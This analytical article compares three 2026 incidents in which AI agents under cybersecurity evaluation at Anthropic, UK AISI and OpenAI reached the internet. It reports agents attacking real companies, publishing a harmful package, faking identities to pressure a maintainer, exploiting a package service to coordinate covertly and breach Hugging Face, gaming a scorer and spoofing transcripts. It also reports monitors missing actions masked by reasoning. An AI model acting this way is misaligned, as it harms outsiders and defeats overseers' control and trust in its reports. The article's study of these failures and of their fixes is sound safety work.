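In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that they had misjudged their own agents' access. Anthropic thought some of its agents were offline when they had an open internet connection. UK AISI had deliberately put its agents online, but without giving them rules for how to behave there. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but its agents got around the block through a service the company had provided. In all three cases, agents then acted against real people or organisations.

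| | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared access | No internet; no statement of which systems were in scope | Internet for downloading tools; no rules about outsiders | Isolated sandbox, with packages from an internal service |
| Enforced access | Open internet | Open internet | No direct internet; a package service that many workloads shared |
| Used access | Agents entered outside systems in seven known runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Agents used the service to exchange messages, reach the internet and enter Hugging Face's systems |
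| How the evaluator found out | Its own review of old transcripts | General monitoring of network traffic | Internal alerts, several of which did not stop the tests |

### An open connection nobody had noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it searched its past cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Irregular had built the environments, and in each test the agent had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The prompt told the agent it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could search.

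Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve its task, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely inspect new packages. In the sixth run, the environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, and an unreleased research model then looked elsewhere and broke into systems unrelated to the test.

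In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found while assembling material for METR's independent review. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is only weak evidence that the scan misses few incidents, because a scan that catches 80% of them would still find all four about 41% of the time.

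Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it is online by mistake. Calculating that would require the number of runs with an open connection, and ideally the number in which the agent had also run out of legitimate routes. The first figure Anthropic published counts runs in which access was possible, a much looser condition.

An access record copied from the prompts would have listed "Internet: none" for all seven runs. A connection test from each machine would have shown that this was wrong before the first run began. Neither of the two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything, so evaluators could not rely on the affected companies to alert them.

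### Internet access granted on purpose

At UK AISI, the declared access matched the enforced access. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

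The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. The table gives rates calculated from these run counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
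| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

A split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to act out of scope and the runs were independent. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub, so one agent's conduct could raise the count in several runs. Some runs also had the faulty prompt mentioned earlier, which could make the rates misleading if one model received it more often.

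The zero for the other five models is weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's rate of 21% would also score zero in nine runs about 12% of the time. Comparing 17 actions with two would be even less reliable, since a single agent took most of the 19 in one sustained sequence.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but UK AISI's security team didn't notice unusual data transfers until 28 July. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which came from general monitoring of the institute's systems because nobody had set up real-time monitoring for this evaluation. UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, even though the agents there had explicit instructions to attack.

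### A package service that led outside

OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents a usable computer, and separate controls limited its network connections. Agents got packages from an internal service instead of public registries. This service resembled the package server in the three-machine example, except that it could fetch material from outside, and many workloads shared the service and a credential for it.

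Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's network controls did block one agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet from its sandbox. A connection test like the one in the three-machine record could therefore have passed, even though agents could still reach the internet through the package service, which was a permitted destination. To find that route, an evaluator would have had to test what the package service could be made to fetch.

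OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signs of trouble:

- **12–13 May:** During training, agents whose tasks depended on missing files began leaving requests for each other in the package service.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw them exchanging messages and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cyber test. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
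- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity made the service unavailable. Responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and began repairs.
- **7 July:** Cyber tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. It also says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Earlier detection would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and the people who received the June alert let the test continue.

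The tasks gave agents a reason to look for other routes. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of this concentration is expected, because an agent has little reason to ask for help with a task it has finished. Some of the 198 may also be impossible and others just very hard, and OpenAI's figures don't show which are which. Even so, the concentration is strong enough to make unsolvable tasks a safety concern as well as a scoring problem.

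### Configuration, instructions and model behaviour

Commentators assigned responsibility for the UK AISI incident differently, each naming one of its causes. Scientific American's headline was *AI agents went rogue again*, while Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

Configuration was a necessary cause in all three incidents, since an agent cannot attack an outside system it has no route to. But configuration does not explain why 112 of UK AISI's 122 runs had no unsanctioned actions, or why Opus 4.7 continued in four runs after writing that its target was real.

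Anthropic's September assessment provides better evidence than the incident narratives because it includes experiments. Anthropic restarted its models from selected points in the transcripts, changed some of their input text, and compared what they did next.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
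| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's message forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | Stopped in 0% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the scope immediately beforehand | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |

Information about permission made a large difference to Opus 4.7, while whether the company was real made almost none. This supports the view that missing scope instructions contributed to the incident. In the Mythos 5 results, a reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns, which suggests that a sentence about scope at the start of a run that lasts 10 to 34 hours may not be enough. But Anthropic inserted these reminders when the model was already close to a harmful action, so the experiment does not show how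 well a clear scope statement in the original prompt would have worked.

In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the run in which the research model had lost its target and started searching for others. This time, an instruction said the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up during the real incident, after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times before the run ended. Least privilege is usually a reason to remove affordances, but every agent under test should have a working way to stop.

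Model behaviour also mattered. During its incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later showed the same model each tool result on its own, it classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Adding evidence that the environment was real made the model much more likely to write that the target might be real, but had no clear effect on what it did. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. In replays where a message stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

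The best evidence for differences between models comes from a simulated version of the incidents, in which the task had no solution within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Since all three faced the same type of scenario, access alone cannot explain the gap. The absolute rates are less informative, because another AI system ran the scenario and tried to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly written that something about the situation was fake.

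These causes are hard to separate because one can produce another. OpenAI's research model did much of its training while the package service offered an unintended message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that some runs had earned rewards for probing the infrastructure, and that such probing became more common over time. The behaviour OpenAI saw in July may therefore have come partly from an access error in May. OpenAI's comparison with its production harness also suggests that a model's behaviour depends on the software around it.

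Configuration still deserves an evaluator's attention first, because the evaluator can decide and check whether a machine can reach the internet. Nobody can yet reliably predict how a new model will respond to an impossible task or an ambiguous prompt, and finding out is often the purpose of the test.

The three reports cover only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so they cannot establish how often such incidents happen or which organisation tests most safely. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. An organisation that searches 481 million transcripts will also tend to find more incidents than one that searches none, so a longer list may reflect better checking.

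### Who investigated, and what they stood to gain

Each organisation wrote the main account of its own incident. In July, Anthropic judged its cases to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. It was also cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. When it replayed the moment at which the research model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

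If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping the model, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 12 stretches. If the chances were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is more likely. Anthropic's retraction went against its own interest, which makes its later account more credible. Its finding that newer Claude models behave better is in its interest, so outsiders have more reason to want that finding checked.

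OpenAI emphasises that the incident was an outlier, that it never intended to release the research model, and that its production safeguards would have detected the behaviour. All three points may be correct, but the last offers little help to evaluators. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own classifiers, reporting that they would have triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. This is probably because the instructions described an offensive cyber exercise, and the classifiers would have prevented the incidents by blocking the test.

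UK AISI has no product to defend, but it has a reputation as an evaluator to protect. It described the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover. However, the test was meant to measure cyber capability, and a security team discovered the behaviour while watching for unusual traffic. The institute was open about its own part in the incident.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the first outside review, which covered the OpenAI case. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 took part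 in the attack. Even if all three researchers had worked all six days, each would have had to read about 3,900 messages a day to cover them all.

The review's account of the agents' motive differs in emphasis from OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that they had developed a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. If the agents wanted answers, evaluators could reduce the temptation by keeping solutions off public websites. That would not have helped if the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked, in which case the scorer itself needed better protection.

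noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI says it saw no attempt to manipulate a run's record that affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the agents put false material in the text of a run while a separate log kept the original. Either way, an evaluator who relied only on the agent's own output could have been wrong about which access the agent used.

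Greenblatt notes that OpenAI set the period under review, which ran from 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore concentrated on what the agents did, while most of the missed warnings came before that period. Its findings are good evidence about the agents but much weaker evidence about why people at OpenAI allowed the tests to continue. The researchers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so.

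METR is partly independent of AI companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, which it also uses for research and engineering, and it could not easily do its work without this support.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than the OpenAI review. It covers eight weeks of work, with a possible extension, and lets METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and hear confidential information from employees. In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, so it does not confirm Anthropic's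 account of them. UK AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its case and was still settling the scope.

### What the evaluators changed

UK AISI's new requirement to justify internet access will help only if evaluators also have to address narrower alternatives. The institute already had a reason for the open connection in July, but a server stocked with software packages might have met much of the need for tools. The institute is also adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, introducing live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

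Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under a set of practices that every outside partner must accept if it tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic says it follows them internally too:

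- Cyber tests run in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and someone verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model under test tries to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
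- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run, alerts a person and ends the run if the agent exceeds it.

Anthropic also asks partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the configuration is wrong, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and may give the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

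Anthropic found in its own tests that the required monitoring can fail when the monitor reads the agent's reasoning. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning should therefore also judge the agent's actions without it. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors reliably catch these behaviours, although it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

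OpenAI made the most drastic immediate change. On 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym tests, required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in small virtual machines, and at first denied them all outbound network access. It later removed the package service from that environment. Its longer-term design allows connections only to a short list of approved destinations and bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. Two separate layers of controls enforce these limits, so one undiscovered flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to bypass them.

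OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff had seen no need to stop a test that was already behaving strangely, but under the new procedure they would have had to justify continuing it.
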